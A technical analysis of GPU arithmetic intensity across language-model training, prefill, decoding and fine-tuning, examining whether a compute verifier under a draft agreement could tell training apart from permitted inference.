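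The 7.9% is higher than the roofline limit for one to eight requests, which is at most 3.7% of peak on this chip. Siavashi and colleagues explain that the H100's matrix instructions process 64 rows at a time. With one request, one row holds a token and the other 63 hold zeros, but the counter registers all 64 as work. After correcting for this, they estimate that one multiplication for a single request in Llama 3 8B did useful arithmetic at 0.11% of the chip's peak.

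This padding inflates the arithmetic intensity that a verifier would calculate from the counters. Readings of 7.9% of peak arithmetic and 64% of peak bandwidth imply roughly 26 FLOP per byte, although the useful intensity was between 1 and 8. The chip would still not appear compute-bound, because 26 is far below the threshold of 214 FLOP per byte, but the verifier could not reliably estimate how many requests it was serving.

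The contrast was much weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the one mixture-of-experts model in the test. Its expert layers registered 20.5% of peak arithmetic in decoding and 31.6% in prefill. A threshold that cleanly separates the two phases in ordinary models might fail on a model like this.

In a second measurement, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026, *RPU*) ran Llama 3 70B itself with 8-bit weights on four H100s, serving 32 requests with prompts of about 16,000 tokens. The chips drew 90% of their rated power in prefill but only 34% in decoding. Assuming a 16-bit cache, the combined formula gives an intensity of about 24 for decoding, which would let an H100 use 8% of its peak 16-bit arithmetic at full memory bandwidth. The chips' memory ran at only 32% of its peak bandwidth, so they would have used between 2 and 3% of their peak arithmetic.

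Decoding can use only a third of a chip's peak memory bandwidth, even though memory is supposed to limit it. Chen found the same problem with a single request on a model with 7 billion weights, where the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, compared with 81% for the L4. Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead, the time the host computer needs to start each of the many small operations in a pass. This overhead overlaps with reading the weights on a slow chip, but a fast chip finishes reading sooner, so the overhead adds to the total time.

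To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of operations once and replayed it without the host's involvement. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, as the explanation predicts. But the H100 still reached only about a third of its peak bandwidth, so launch overhead can't be the only cause. Adiletta and colleagues point to other causes, including matrices too small to use the full memory bandwidth. In their tests, an H100 reached its full bandwidth only when it had more than about 1 GB to read at once, and splitting a model across several chips makes each piece smaller.

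Decoding for one user on an H100 is often limited by neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth. Premise 1 still holds in the form the intensity cue needs, because time spent waiting lowers the rates of arithmetic and memory traffic by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. But a verifier could not rely on saturated memory as the sign of inference, since an H100 serving a few users can leave two-thirds of its bandwidth idle.

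## Why a training step is compute-bound, and which parts are not

Unlike a decoding pass, a training step works on text that already exists, so the model can predict every next token of a passage at once. A passage often contains 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and each read of the weights serves all of them.

### Three multiplications per weight matrix

Multiplying 8,192 tokens by a weight matrix 8,192 numbers wide has an intensity of about 2,730 FLOP per byte, nine times the H100's ridge point. Decoding eight requests with Llama 3 70B in 16-bit format reached 8 FLOP per byte.

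The forward pass multiplies the tokens by each weight matrix once. The backward pass works back through the layers from the model's error and performs two multiplications at each matrix. One multiplies the error signal from the later layers by the weights, which produces the error signal for the layer before. The other multiplies the same incoming signal by the inputs saved from the forward pass, which produces the *gradient*, a number for each weight that measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Both use matrices of the same sizes as the forward multiplication, so they have the same intensity in 16-bit numbers. Many programs add the gradient to a running total in 32 bits, which lowers the intensity of the gradient multiplication to about 1,370.

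Each weight therefore takes 2 operations per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. This gives the usual training rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) lists beside 2 for inference. Both figures need an extra term for attention, which grows with the length of the passage. Without that term, training Llama 3 70B on one 8,192-token passage takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 3.5 seconds on an H100 running at its full arithmetic rate.

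Attention also has a high intensity in training because all the tokens of a passage can share the keys and values, whereas in decoding each new token requires reading the whole KV cache. For a head of dimension 128 and a passage of S tokens, attention takes about 256S² operations and moves about 1,024S bytes, provided that the scores stay in the chip's fast storage. The intensity is then about S/4 operations per byte, or about 2,000 for 8,192 tokens.

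Splitting a matrix across chips lowers these figures, because each chip gets a narrower piece. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the columns, the arithmetic intensity of the multiplication above falls from 2,730 to about 820 FLOP per byte, which is still well above the ridge point.

### The weight update

The most common optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, write the update as:

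m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here g is the gradient, m and v are the two averages, θ is the weight and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The remaining symbols are constants. If each multiplication, addition, division and square root counts as one operation, the update takes 12 operations per weight.

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists what the chips store for each weight: a 16-bit copy for the multiplications (2 bytes), a 16-bit gradient (2 bytes), a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes) and the two averages in 32 bits (8 bytes). The update reads 14 bytes, everything except the 16-bit copy, and writes 14 bytes, everything except the gradient. It performs twelve operations for those 28 bytes, so its intensity is 0.43 operations per byte, lower than that of decoding for a single user.

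The weight update takes the same time however many tokens the training step processes. For each weight, the update moves 28 bytes, which takes an H100 as long as that weight's matrix arithmetic for about 1,380 tokens at full speed. If a run updates its weights every 8,192 tokens, the update takes about 17% as long as the matrix multiplications. Large runs update every 4 million tokens, which reduces this to 0.03%, assuming that the chips divide the optimiser's averages among themselves instead of each keeping a full set. In the measurements in *Chopper* (2025), matrix multiplication time also grows with the amount of text, while optimiser time stays constant.

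According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, this memory limit is the likely cause of the dip in supply current at the update. But not every optimiser is memory-bound. Muon, a newer one, applies a series of matrix multiplications to each matrix's averaged gradient, and these have high intensity when the matrices are large. *Dion3* (2026) estimates that this procedure would take 1.9% of the training time of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, under very optimistic assumptions, and 17% in a less favourable case.

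### Normalisation and other element-wise operations

Between the matrix multiplications, the chip rescales each token's numbers (normalisation), adds each block's output to its input (residual addition) and applies activation functions. These operations read and write many numbers but do little arithmetic on each. *RPEG* (2026), a model of training costs, treats them as limited by memory bandwidth. *Chronicals* (2026) gives a figure of 0.375 FLOP per byte for calculating the error at the end of the forward pass, and concludes that most operations in training are memory-bound. Most operations can be memory-bound even though the few compute-bound ones do most of the arithmetic.

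Llama 3 70B has about 875 million weights per layer, so a forward pass takes 1.75 billion operations per token in each layer, or 1.8 microseconds at an H100's full speed. The layer's two normalisations, two residual additions and activation function move about 336,000 bytes per token, which takes 0.1 microseconds, so these steps add an estimated 6% to the time for the layer's forward pass.

The same count gives the intensity of the whole layer. The matrix multiplications and attention read and write about 311,000 bytes of inputs and outputs per token, and the weights add another 214,000 bytes per token when divided among 8,192 tokens. The whole layer's total is about 861,000 bytes per token, which gives the forward pass an average intensity of about 2,000 FLOP per byte. The backward pass has twice the operations and roughly twice the bytes, so its average is similar. Intensity measured with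 a counter would be somewhat lower, since real programs fetch some numbers more than once.

Measured times are less favourable than the estimate. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA reports that matrix multiplications took about 70% of the execution time for Llama 3 405B, an ordinary model, and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. NVIDIA attributes the remainder to operations whose total time depends more on how many there are than on how much arithmetic they do. One reason is the launch overhead that also slows decoding.

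### Communication between chips

Large runs train many copies of the model on different text. Before each update, the copies must average their gradients, and in the standard method each chip sends nearly twice the size of the gradients it holds. For a model with 8 billion weights and 16-bit gradients, that is about 32 GB. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster whose chips could each send 50 GB per second to other racks, so the transfer would take 0.64 seconds. A chip doing 400 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic needs about one second for the forward and backward passes on 8,192 tokens. Operators therefore send the gradients of the later layers while the chip is still computing those of the earlier ones, and process more text before each update.

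*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead at 10–15% when the weights are divided among 64 chips. Splitting the layers into four successive stages adds 15–25% idle time. At the start of a step, the later stages wait for the forward pass to reach them, and at the end they have no work left while the backward pass returns to the first stage.

Mixture-of-experts models also have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts. NVIDIA found that this took 30–40% of a DeepSeek-V3 step on H100s, and less than 5% once the chips calculated at the same time. However, the overlapped communication occupied 20 of each chip's processors and made the matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that overlapping can slow the calculations by more than the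 communication time it hides. During Beam's training, by contrast, a normalisation program delayed communication by using too many processors, and replacing it shortened the whole step by 10%.

As in decoding, the waiting lowers utilisation but hardly affects intensity.

### Small expert matrices

The expert layers are the one place where the matrix multiplications themselves can become memory-bound. For an expert that receives Tₑ tokens, Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *SonicMoE*, derive this intensity for the forward pass in 16-bit numbers:

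intensity = 3 / (2/d + 2/n + 3/Tₑ)

Here d is the length of each token's list of numbers and n is the expert's inner width. Narrower experts lower the intensity, as does splitting the same text among more experts, because each expert then gets fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has d = 7,168 and n = 2,048. NVIDIA gives a figure of 128 tokens per expert for this model, which makes the intensity about 120. Reaching the H100's ridge point would take about 340 tokens per expert.

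However, the figure of 128 tokens per expert assumes a single 4,096-token passage, with each token going to 8 of 256 experts. In NVIDIA's tests, 64 chips shared the experts. If each chip contributed one passage, an expert would receive about 8,000 tokens and its intensity would be about 1,850. Whether an expert layer is memory-bound in training therefore depends on how many chips pool their tokens, and an operator who wants speed will pool as many as the network allows.

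The weight update also takes longer relative to the arithmetic in these models. Tao and colleagues point out that the update's time depends on the total number of weights, while the amount of arithmetic depends on the number each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many weights as it uses for any one token, so an update takes an H100 as long as the matrix arithmetic for about 25,000 tokens, compared with 1,380 in an ordinary model. NVIDIA's tests processed 33.6 million tokens per update, so the update would still take less than 0.1% as long as the matrix arithmetic.

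### How much of the peak training runs reach

The useful rate in the table includes only the operations that MFU counts. MFU is this rate divided by the chip's peak rate for the number format in use. The last column is the useful rate divided by the chip's memory bandwidth, which is the lowest arithmetic intensity the run could have had.

| Model | Chips | Format | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | MFU | Lowest possible intensity |
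|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | H100 | 16-bit | 425 | 43% | 127 |
| Olmo 3 32B | H100 | 16-bit | 405 | 41% | 121 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 32% | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 19% | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% | 107 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 21% | 131 |
| Olmo-core test model, 1.2 trillion weights | 512 B300 | 8-bit | 858 | 19% | 107 |
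| Beam, 501 billion weights | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 473 | 21% | 59 |

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports on two dense models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the other models in the table are all mixture-of-experts. The Qwen and DeepSeek rows are NVIDIA benchmarks in which the software forced every expert to take an equal share of the tokens, so a real run would probably be slower. The 1.2-trillion row comes from Tao and colleagues, and Beam is a finished model from the company Reflection. For comparison, *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s in 2024.

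MFU has fallen as companies have moved to mixture-of-experts models and faster chips. Faster arithmetic shortens the matrix multiplications but not the communication or the host's delays, so those take up a larger share of the step. On the GB200, switching DeepSeek-V3 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled the chip's peak rate but raised the useful rate by only 22%. Recalculating intermediate results to save memory also reduces throughput, by about a fifth in a test by Tao and colleagues.

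Interruptions lower the average further. Beam's MFU was 21% in steady operation but 18% across all steps, because the run restarted 103 times and usually took more than half an hour to get back near full speed. Training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Over the run's 21.9 days, the chips averaged about 13% of their peak.

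These figures make "compute-bound" a doubtful description of a whole training step. A chip at 20% of its peak spends most of its time on something other than full-speed matrix arithmetic, although *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) calls the compute-bound case typical of production training. The intensity cue depends on a high ratio of operations to bytes. Utilisation alone guarantees only the modest values in the last column, which are still well above the 1 to 32 FLOP per byte of Llama 3 70B serving one to eight users. The argument for the much higher figure of about 2,000 depends on counting the bytes, and it is stronger for ordinary models than for mixtures of experts.

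MFU also depends on what the developer counts. Reflection reported 13.7% when it continued Beam's training with a context of 32,000 tokens, and 7.7% with 512,000. Its formula omits attention arithmetic, which was only about 2% of the total in the main run but grows with context. NVIDIA's figures for Qwen3-235B on GB300 chips include attention, and a context of 131,072 tokens raised the rate from 974 to 1,150 TFLOP/s even though the chips processed only a quarter as many tokens per second. In 4-bit training, MFU can exceed 100% if the developer divides by the 16-bit peak, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does.

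A verifier's counters would also register the operations used for attention and for recalculating results. In an example from *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), the developers' software reported an MFU of 26% for an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 GB200s. Including the repeated forward pass raised this to 33%, close to the 34% from a separate utilisation measure.

### Training with small batches

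In training, the batch size is the amount of text used for each weight update. Large runs use millions of tokens, and many researchers believed that very small batches made training unstable. Marek and colleagues trained models on a single passage per update and found that the instability came largely from leaving β₂ unchanged when the batch shrank, which makes Adam average the squared gradient over too little text. They instead keep the averaging period constant in tokens, so a β₂ of 0.95 for 512 passages becomes 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999, for one passage.

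With this change, single-passage batches matched or beat larger ones in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. For the largest model, plain gradient descent, which keeps no averages, did as well as a standard Adam setup with 512 passages per update.

A batch of one does not mean the same thing as in decoding, where it supplies one token per pass. In training it supplies a whole passage. Even a 512-token passage, the length in the smallest of these experiments, would give a multiplication 8,192 numbers wide an intensity of 455. What brings the average down is the weight update, which now comes after every passage. For a model with the layers of Llama 3 70B, adding Adam's 28 bytes per weight to the earlier count gives these averages for a whole step:

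| Tokens per update | Average intensity (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|
| 4 million | about 2,000 |
| 8,192 | about 940 |
| 1,900 | about 295 (the H100's ridge point) |
| 512 | about 87 |
| 170 | about 30 |

Training on one long passage at a time therefore stays well above the ridge point. A run would have to update its weights every couple of hundred tokens to have an intensity as low as that of decoding for a handful of users. Plain gradient descent makes such a low intensity harder to reach, because it moves only about 6 bytes per weight and would have an average intensity of about 230 at 512 tokens.

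Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that still gives the highest speed. They put this at several hundred tokens per chip or more, which can mean a few thousand tokens on a single chip and many millions on a large cluster. A company training on thousands of chips needs a large batch because one passage does not contain enough work to divide among them.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a finished model by keeping its original weights fixed and training two thin matrices beside each original weight matrix. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 70B, matrices with an inner width of 16 add only 0.29% to the number of parameters.

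The thin matrices are memory-bound. Their intensity in FLOP per byte is about equal to their inner width, which is 16 here, because the chip reads or writes each token's full list of numbers but does little arithmetic on it. Zhu and colleagues found that the thin matrices slowed a layer's forward pass by about 40% and raised its memory traffic to 2.64 times that of the original layer. The original matrix took 59% of the layer's time, the thin matrices took 11%, and element-wise operations on the same large lists took 30%.

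The average intensity is still high. The layer in this test was 4,096 numbers wide and processed 8,192 tokens, so the original matrix has an intensity of about 1,640. Dividing by 2.64 leaves about 620, twice the H100's ridge point. Zhu and colleagues write that fine-tuning already has enough arithmetic intensity because it processes full sequences.

In low-rank training, the original weights need no gradients, so the backward pass performs one multiplication per original matrix instead of two, and the total is about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. The optimiser also has very few weights to change, so the memory-bound update almost disappears. A chip doing low-rank training would still register as compute-bound, but almost all of its work is multiplying many tokens by fixed weights, as in prefill.

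## Prompt processing as compute-bound inference

Premise 3 states that permitted inference is mostly memory-bound decoding, but every request starts with prefill, which runs the same forward pass as a training step. According to *SARATHI* (Agrawal, Panwar and colleagues, 2023), when prefill processes B requests of L tokens each, every layer multiplies B × L lists of numbers, one per token, by its weights. Decoding has the same shapes with L equal to 1. The forward pass of training on B passages of L tokens has the same shapes as prefill.

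### How long a prompt has to be

By the earlier count for Llama 3 70B, a forward pass through each layer takes 1.75 billion operations per token and moves about 647,000 bytes per token, plus 1.75 GB of weights shared by all the tokens. A prompt of about 330 tokens is enough to reach the H100's ridge point of 295 operations per byte. Processing several shorter prompts in the same pass can also reach it.

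Agrawal and colleagues measured prefill and decoding on an A6000, a workstation chip, using a model with 13 billion weights. A single 512-token prompt was enough to saturate the chip's arithmetic units. Decoding took 200 times as long per token as prefill with one request, and still 16.7 times as long with 18 requests, the most that fitted in memory at about 1,000 tokens each. Tiwari and colleagues show that prefill's arithmetic intensity keeps growing with prompt length, so longer prompts push it further above the ridge point.

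On newer chips, a prompt has to be longer to become compute-bound. According to vLLM (2026), Rubin has five times the 4-bit arithmetic rate of the GB200 but only about 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, so the minimum length roughly doubles, though it is still only several hundred tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose Llama 3 70B, in 16-bit format on four H100s, receives a 2,000-token prompt and generates a 300-token answer. Prefill takes 280 trillion operations for the weights and 5 trillion for attention. It moves 140 GB of weights and about 104 GB of other data, so its intensity is about 1,170 FLOP per byte. If each of the four chips had to move all of that other data itself, the intensity would still be above 500. At full speed, the arithmetic takes 72 milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 18 milliseconds.

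Decoding takes about 300 passes, each with 146 billion operations and 141 GB of reads. The total is 44 trillion operations and 42 terabytes of reads, and the reads take 3.15 seconds. Prefill accounts for 87% of the tokens and 87% of the operations, but only 2% of the time.

Serving more requests together adds little time to decoding, but arithmetic already limits the speed of prefill, so 64 prompts take 64 times as long as one.

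| Requests served together | Prefill time | Decoding time | Prefill's share of time | Average intensity of both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 s | 3.15 s | 2% | 8 |
| 8 | 0.58 s | 3.26 s | 15% | 58 |
| 64 | 4.6 s | 4.1 s | 53% | 296 |

With 64 requests, the average intensity is almost exactly the H100's ridge point, and nobody has trained anything.

Prefill's share is even larger in a published measurement. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how SGLang's developers ran a DeepSeek model with their serving program. With 2,000-token prompts, each server of eight H100s processed 52,300 prompt tokens per second or generated 22,300 answer tokens per second. At those rates, the request in the example would need 38 milliseconds of a server's time for prefill and 13 for decoding, so prefill would take 74%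 of the chip time. Counting only multiplication by the weights, the prefill servers did about 480 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic per chip, compared with 368 TFLOP/s in NVIDIA's training benchmark for DeepSeek-V3 on the same kind of chip.

### What prefill lacks

Prefill has no backward pass, so it does a third of the arithmetic of a training step on the same amount of text. But the backward pass has about the same arithmetic intensity as the forward pass, so three prefill passes and one training step would be hard to tell apart by counting operations and bytes.

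Prefill also produces no gradients, so copies of the model serving different users don't need to average gradients over the network. It doesn't update the weights either, so the chips don't have to store the optimiser's running averages. A 70-billion-weight model needs 140 GB for inference, compared with about 1,120 GB for training with Adam, before counting saved intermediate results.

A verifier might detect these differences from memory use, network traffic or timing, but they barely affect arithmetic intensity, because even the memory-bound weight update takes up a negligible share of a large run. Idle gaps are also a poor sign of training. Agrawal and colleagues found that inference has them too, even without a backward pass to wait for, because prompts of different lengths take different times to process. Some classifiers in monitoring experiments have mistaken prefill for training.

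### How much of real serving is prefill

The best public figures for chip time come from DeepSeek, which described 24 hours of its service on 27–28 February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. The service received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, so 78% of all tokens were input.

However, the chips did not have to process 342 billion of DeepSeek's input tokens, because the service loaded their stored KV cache instead of repeating the prefill. A service can do this when a prompt begins with text it has processed before, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Input made up 61% of the tokens that the chips did process.

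Prefill's share of the operations was lower than its 61% share of the tokens, unless attention took as much arithmetic for the average prompt token as for the average output token. Multiplying by the weights takes about 74 billion operations for each token of either kind. With DeepSeek's compressed cache, attention takes about another 85 billion for the average output token, which had 4,989 tokens of context before it.

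DeepSeek reported that a server with eight H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) handled either 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, or 14,800 output tokens per second. Dividing the day's tokens by these rates implies that prefill took 42% of the server time and that an average of 227 servers were in use, which agrees with the 226.75 reported in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

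Premise 3 thus held for DeepSeek's service only narrowly, and only when measured by chip time. The prefill was also large in absolute terms, since multiplying the uncached input by the weights took about 2 × 10²² FLOP that day. At that rate, the service would take about seven weeks to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on training in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

Later records contain a much higher proportion of input.

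| Service | Input tokens per output token | After removing cached input |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Inference platform, April 2025 to April 2026 | 14 | not known |
| Coding agents, September 2025 to June 2026 | 294 | 12.5 |

The second row comes from *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 6.1 billion requests to more than 9,000 models. Over the year, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands. The platform recorded cache use only in the last two months, when most requests reused either almost all of their prompt or almost none.

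Nixon and colleagues also found that decoding still took up most of the time a user waited for a complete answer. But each decoding pass can serve dozens of users at once, so the chips can spend most of their time on prefill.

The third row comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. An agent calls the model again after every command it runs or file it reads, and each call includes the whole session so far. The median call had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. More than 70% of the uncached input came from the few calls that added at least 10,000 tokens.

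Despite these ratios, coding agents can leave chips memory-bound most of the time. Suppose Llama 3 70B handled that median call on four H100s. The 875 new tokens can share one read of the cache, so prefill has a high intensity. But each cached session takes up 39 GB, which leaves room for only four at once. Prefill would then do 80% of the operations in about 8% of the time, because decoding would have to read all four caches for every token. Models with compressed caches can serve more sessions together, which raises prefill's share of the time.

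The amount of prefill also depends on how the operator manages its caches. *TokTier* (2026) recalculated the TraceLab figures and found that 96% of the input was cached when less than a minute had passed since the previous call, but only 17% after more than an hour. Zhu and colleagues estimate that expired caches caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did. Claude and GPT-5.5 also usually reprocessed their own previous answers as new input, apparently because the system did not save the cache from decoding. An operator that wanted an excuse for high arithmetic intensity could create real extra prefill by deleting its caches sooner.

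### Mixing the phases on one chip

Processing a long prompt can delay every other user's answer. Agrawal and colleagues proposed *chunked prefill*, which common serving programs such as vLLM now include. The software splits the prompt into pieces and processes one piece in each pass, together with the next token for each request being decoded. The decoding requests use weights that the chip had to read for the prompt anyway. In the researchers' tests, this made decoding up to ten times faster and the whole service up to 1.33 times faster.

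Chunking removes the alternation between high and low intensity that a monitor might look for. With Llama 3 70B and the 2,000-token prompts from the example, decoding 32 requests alone has an intensity of about 29 FLOP per byte. Adding a 480-token piece of a new prompt raises the intensity of the pass to about 390. There would be enough prompts to do this in only 44% of passes, but the operator could use smaller pieces and put about 213 prompt tokens in every pass. The chip would then run at a steady 200 FLOP per byte, which is below the H100's ridge point and close to the H200's. A verifier could not classify this workload as either prefill or decoding, because every pass includes both.

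### Giving each phase its own chips

*Disaggregated serving* processes prompts on one pool of chips, the prefill pool, and generates answers on another. The prefill pool sends each finished KV cache to the second pool over the network. DeepSeek's service and the SGLang deployment both work this way. The prefill pool does compute-bound work for as long as prompts keep arriving.

This helps a verifier in one respect, because the two phases are no longer mixed together. A verifier using compute accounting could try to rule out training in the decoding pool because of its low arithmetic intensity. But the prefill pool would remain unexplained, and at DeepSeek in February 2025 that pool was equivalent to about 95 servers, or 760 chips, running around the clock.

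Operators also move chips between inference and training. DeepSeek ran inference on all its servers during the day and released some for research and training at night, when it had fewer users. If a server did prefill by day and training by night, its arithmetic intensity could stay high throughout.

By late 2026, companies were building disaggregated systems from different kinds of chips. Cerebras makes wafer-sized processors with enough on-chip memory to hold parts of a model. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a production service in which AMD chips do the prefill and Cerebras chips do the decoding. Cerebras measured five times as much output per megawatt as with its own chips alone, and plans to install hundreds of megawatts of such systems by the end of 2027. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced a similar arrangement in which its GB300 chips do the prefill.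 Operators can switch those chips between prompt processing and "other workloads" as demand changes.

Arithmetic intensity does little to distinguish training from inference in these systems. The Cerebras chips read weights from on-chip memory, so a ratio based on traffic to a separate main memory is of little use for identifying their decoding. The conventional chips, which are best suited to training, handle prompt processing, the part of inference that most resembles training.

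NVIDIA's plans for a chip designed only for prefill have changed repeatedly. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a chip with high arithmetic throughput relative to its memory bandwidth (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025, *Another Giant Leap*). The chip used cheaper, slower memory because bandwidth does not limit prefill (*Rubin CPX*, technical notes). In March 2026 it was missing from NVIDIA's roadmap (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*), and the Groq 3, a chip for decoding, appeared to have taken its place. According to NVIDIA, the Groq system was in full production by August. It shares decoding with the Rubin chips NVIDIA pairs it with, and they compute every layer jointly.

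NVIDIA may bring back its prefill chip, the CPX. Li Jia (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects production of a redesigned version in early 2027, with one CPX for every Rubin chip used for decoding. Kuo also estimates that processing input makes up more than half of all inference work. The new CPX would have nearly the arithmetic rate of an ordinary Rubin and 168 GB of the same type of fast memory, so it could probably train models too, though less efficiently because its links to other chips are slower. A verifier therefore could not treat it as harmless just because NVIDIA sells it for inference.

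### Inference with no decoding at all

Some permitted uses of AI never generate text. A search company may run a model over millions of documents to turn each one into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), so that it can find documents with similar meanings. Other models give a text a single score, for example to filter spam or rank answers. In both cases, the model processes the whole text in one forward pass, so all of the computation resembles prefill. Indexing a large archive could keep thousands of chips compute-bound for days, without the daily rise and fall in demand that a chat service has.

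Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it over a series of forward passes, each of which processes the whole image at once. If the model divides the image into 4,096 patches, each pass has the same matrix shapes as processing a 4,096-token prompt, and a single image may take dozens of passes. Serving such a model can therefore be compute-bound from start to finish, even with one user at a time.

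## Large-batch generation and speculative decoding

Prefill is compute-bound, but premise 3 could still hold if decoding took most of the chip time and stayed memory-bound. Operators can raise the arithmetic intensity of decoding by serving more requests in each pass or by processing several tokens per request in each pass. Both methods get more work out of expensive chips, so operators have good reason to use them whether or not anyone is monitoring.

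### How far a larger batch can go

Llama 3 70B in 16-bit format has an intensity of 8 FLOP per byte when it decodes eight requests at once. The table applies the same formula to larger batches. It also shows how many H100s could hold the weights and KV caches, ignoring the working space the software needs.

| Context (tokens) | Requests | Weights and caches | H100s to hold them | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
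| 1,024 | 64 | 161 GB | 3 | 57 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 312 GB | 4 | 234 |
| 1,024 | 950 | 459 GB | 6 | 295 |
| 8,192 | 64 | 312 GB | 4 | 33 |
| 8,192 | 512 | 1,514 GB | 19 | 55 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 2,889 GB | 37 | 11 |

At 8,192 tokens of context, batching eight times as many requests raises the intensity only from 33 to 55, because key-value caches then make up nine-tenths of the bytes moved. As the batch grows, the intensity approaches a limit of about 60, the ratio of operations to bytes that each extra request adds. At this context length, an H100 therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size and can use at most a fifth of its peak arithmetic throughput. At 131,072 tokens, the limit is about 11, below even the H20's ridge point of 37.

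With a short context of 1,024 tokens, however, the ceiling on arithmetic intensity is 425, and an H100 becomes compute-bound at about 950 requests. That batch would fit on six chips, so an ordinary eight-chip server can hold it.

The H20 becomes compute-bound at a much smaller batch, about 83 requests at 8,192 tokens of context. Serving this batch takes 363 GB of memory, which just fits on four H20s with 96 GB each.

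Two rows of the table need the same amount of memory, because 512 contexts of 1,024 tokens contain as many tokens as 64 contexts of 8,192. The chips read 312 GB per pass in both cases, but the intensity is 234 with 512 contexts and 33 with 64. A verifier who knew only how full the memory was and how fast the chips were reading it could not tell these workloads apart.

### Who can keep a large batch full

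To fill a batch of 950, a chat service needs 950 people waiting for answers from the same copy of the model at the same moment. Offline work, such as generating synthetic data, running a model through a large set of test questions or producing rollouts, avoids this difficulty because a company can queue a million prompts and start a new one whenever an answer finishes. The company can also choose tasks with short contexts and let each answer take several minutes.

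Users of a chat service do mind slow responses. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group serves DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. Its three levels of service allow at most 70, 50 or 30 milliseconds between tokens. To meet these limits, each chip decodes 48, 32 or 12 requests at a time and produces 714, 675 or 423 tokens per second. The fastest service therefore produces 41% fewer tokens per chip than the slowest. SemiAnalysis describes the same pattern in its benchmarks, where slow responses with large batches approach the chip's arithmetic limit and fast responses with small batches depend on memory bandwidth.

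Even offline operators may choose a batch smaller than the largest possible one. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) served OPT-1.3B, a small model, on an H100. Limiting the batch to 96 requests kept 83% of the throughput of the largest batch that fitted in memory and cut the time between tokens from 74 to 14 milliseconds.

### Why two studies disagree about large batches

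Recasens and colleagues conclude that large-batch inference remains memory-bound. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *NanoFlow* that serving language models is compute-bound for most common workloads. Both studies rest on measurements of real chips, but they would lead verifiers to set very different thresholds.

Recasens and colleagues profiled four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. As the batch grew, the arithmetic intensity of the matrix multiplications rose, but that of attention stayed between 0.5 and 1 FLOP per byte. During attention with the largest batches, the chip used more than 90% of the available memory bandwidth and spent over half of its cycles waiting for data. Serving 256 requests at once with OPT-2.7B produced only 34 times as many tokens per second as serving one.

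The NanoFlow study used Llama 2 70B on eight A100s. Each pass processed 2,048 tokens, some from requests being decoded and others from new prompts. The study's figures for every operation in the pass add up to 285 trillion floating-point operations and 721 GB of memory traffic, or about 395 FLOP per byte. The A100's ridge point is 153, so the pass as a whole is clearly compute-bound.

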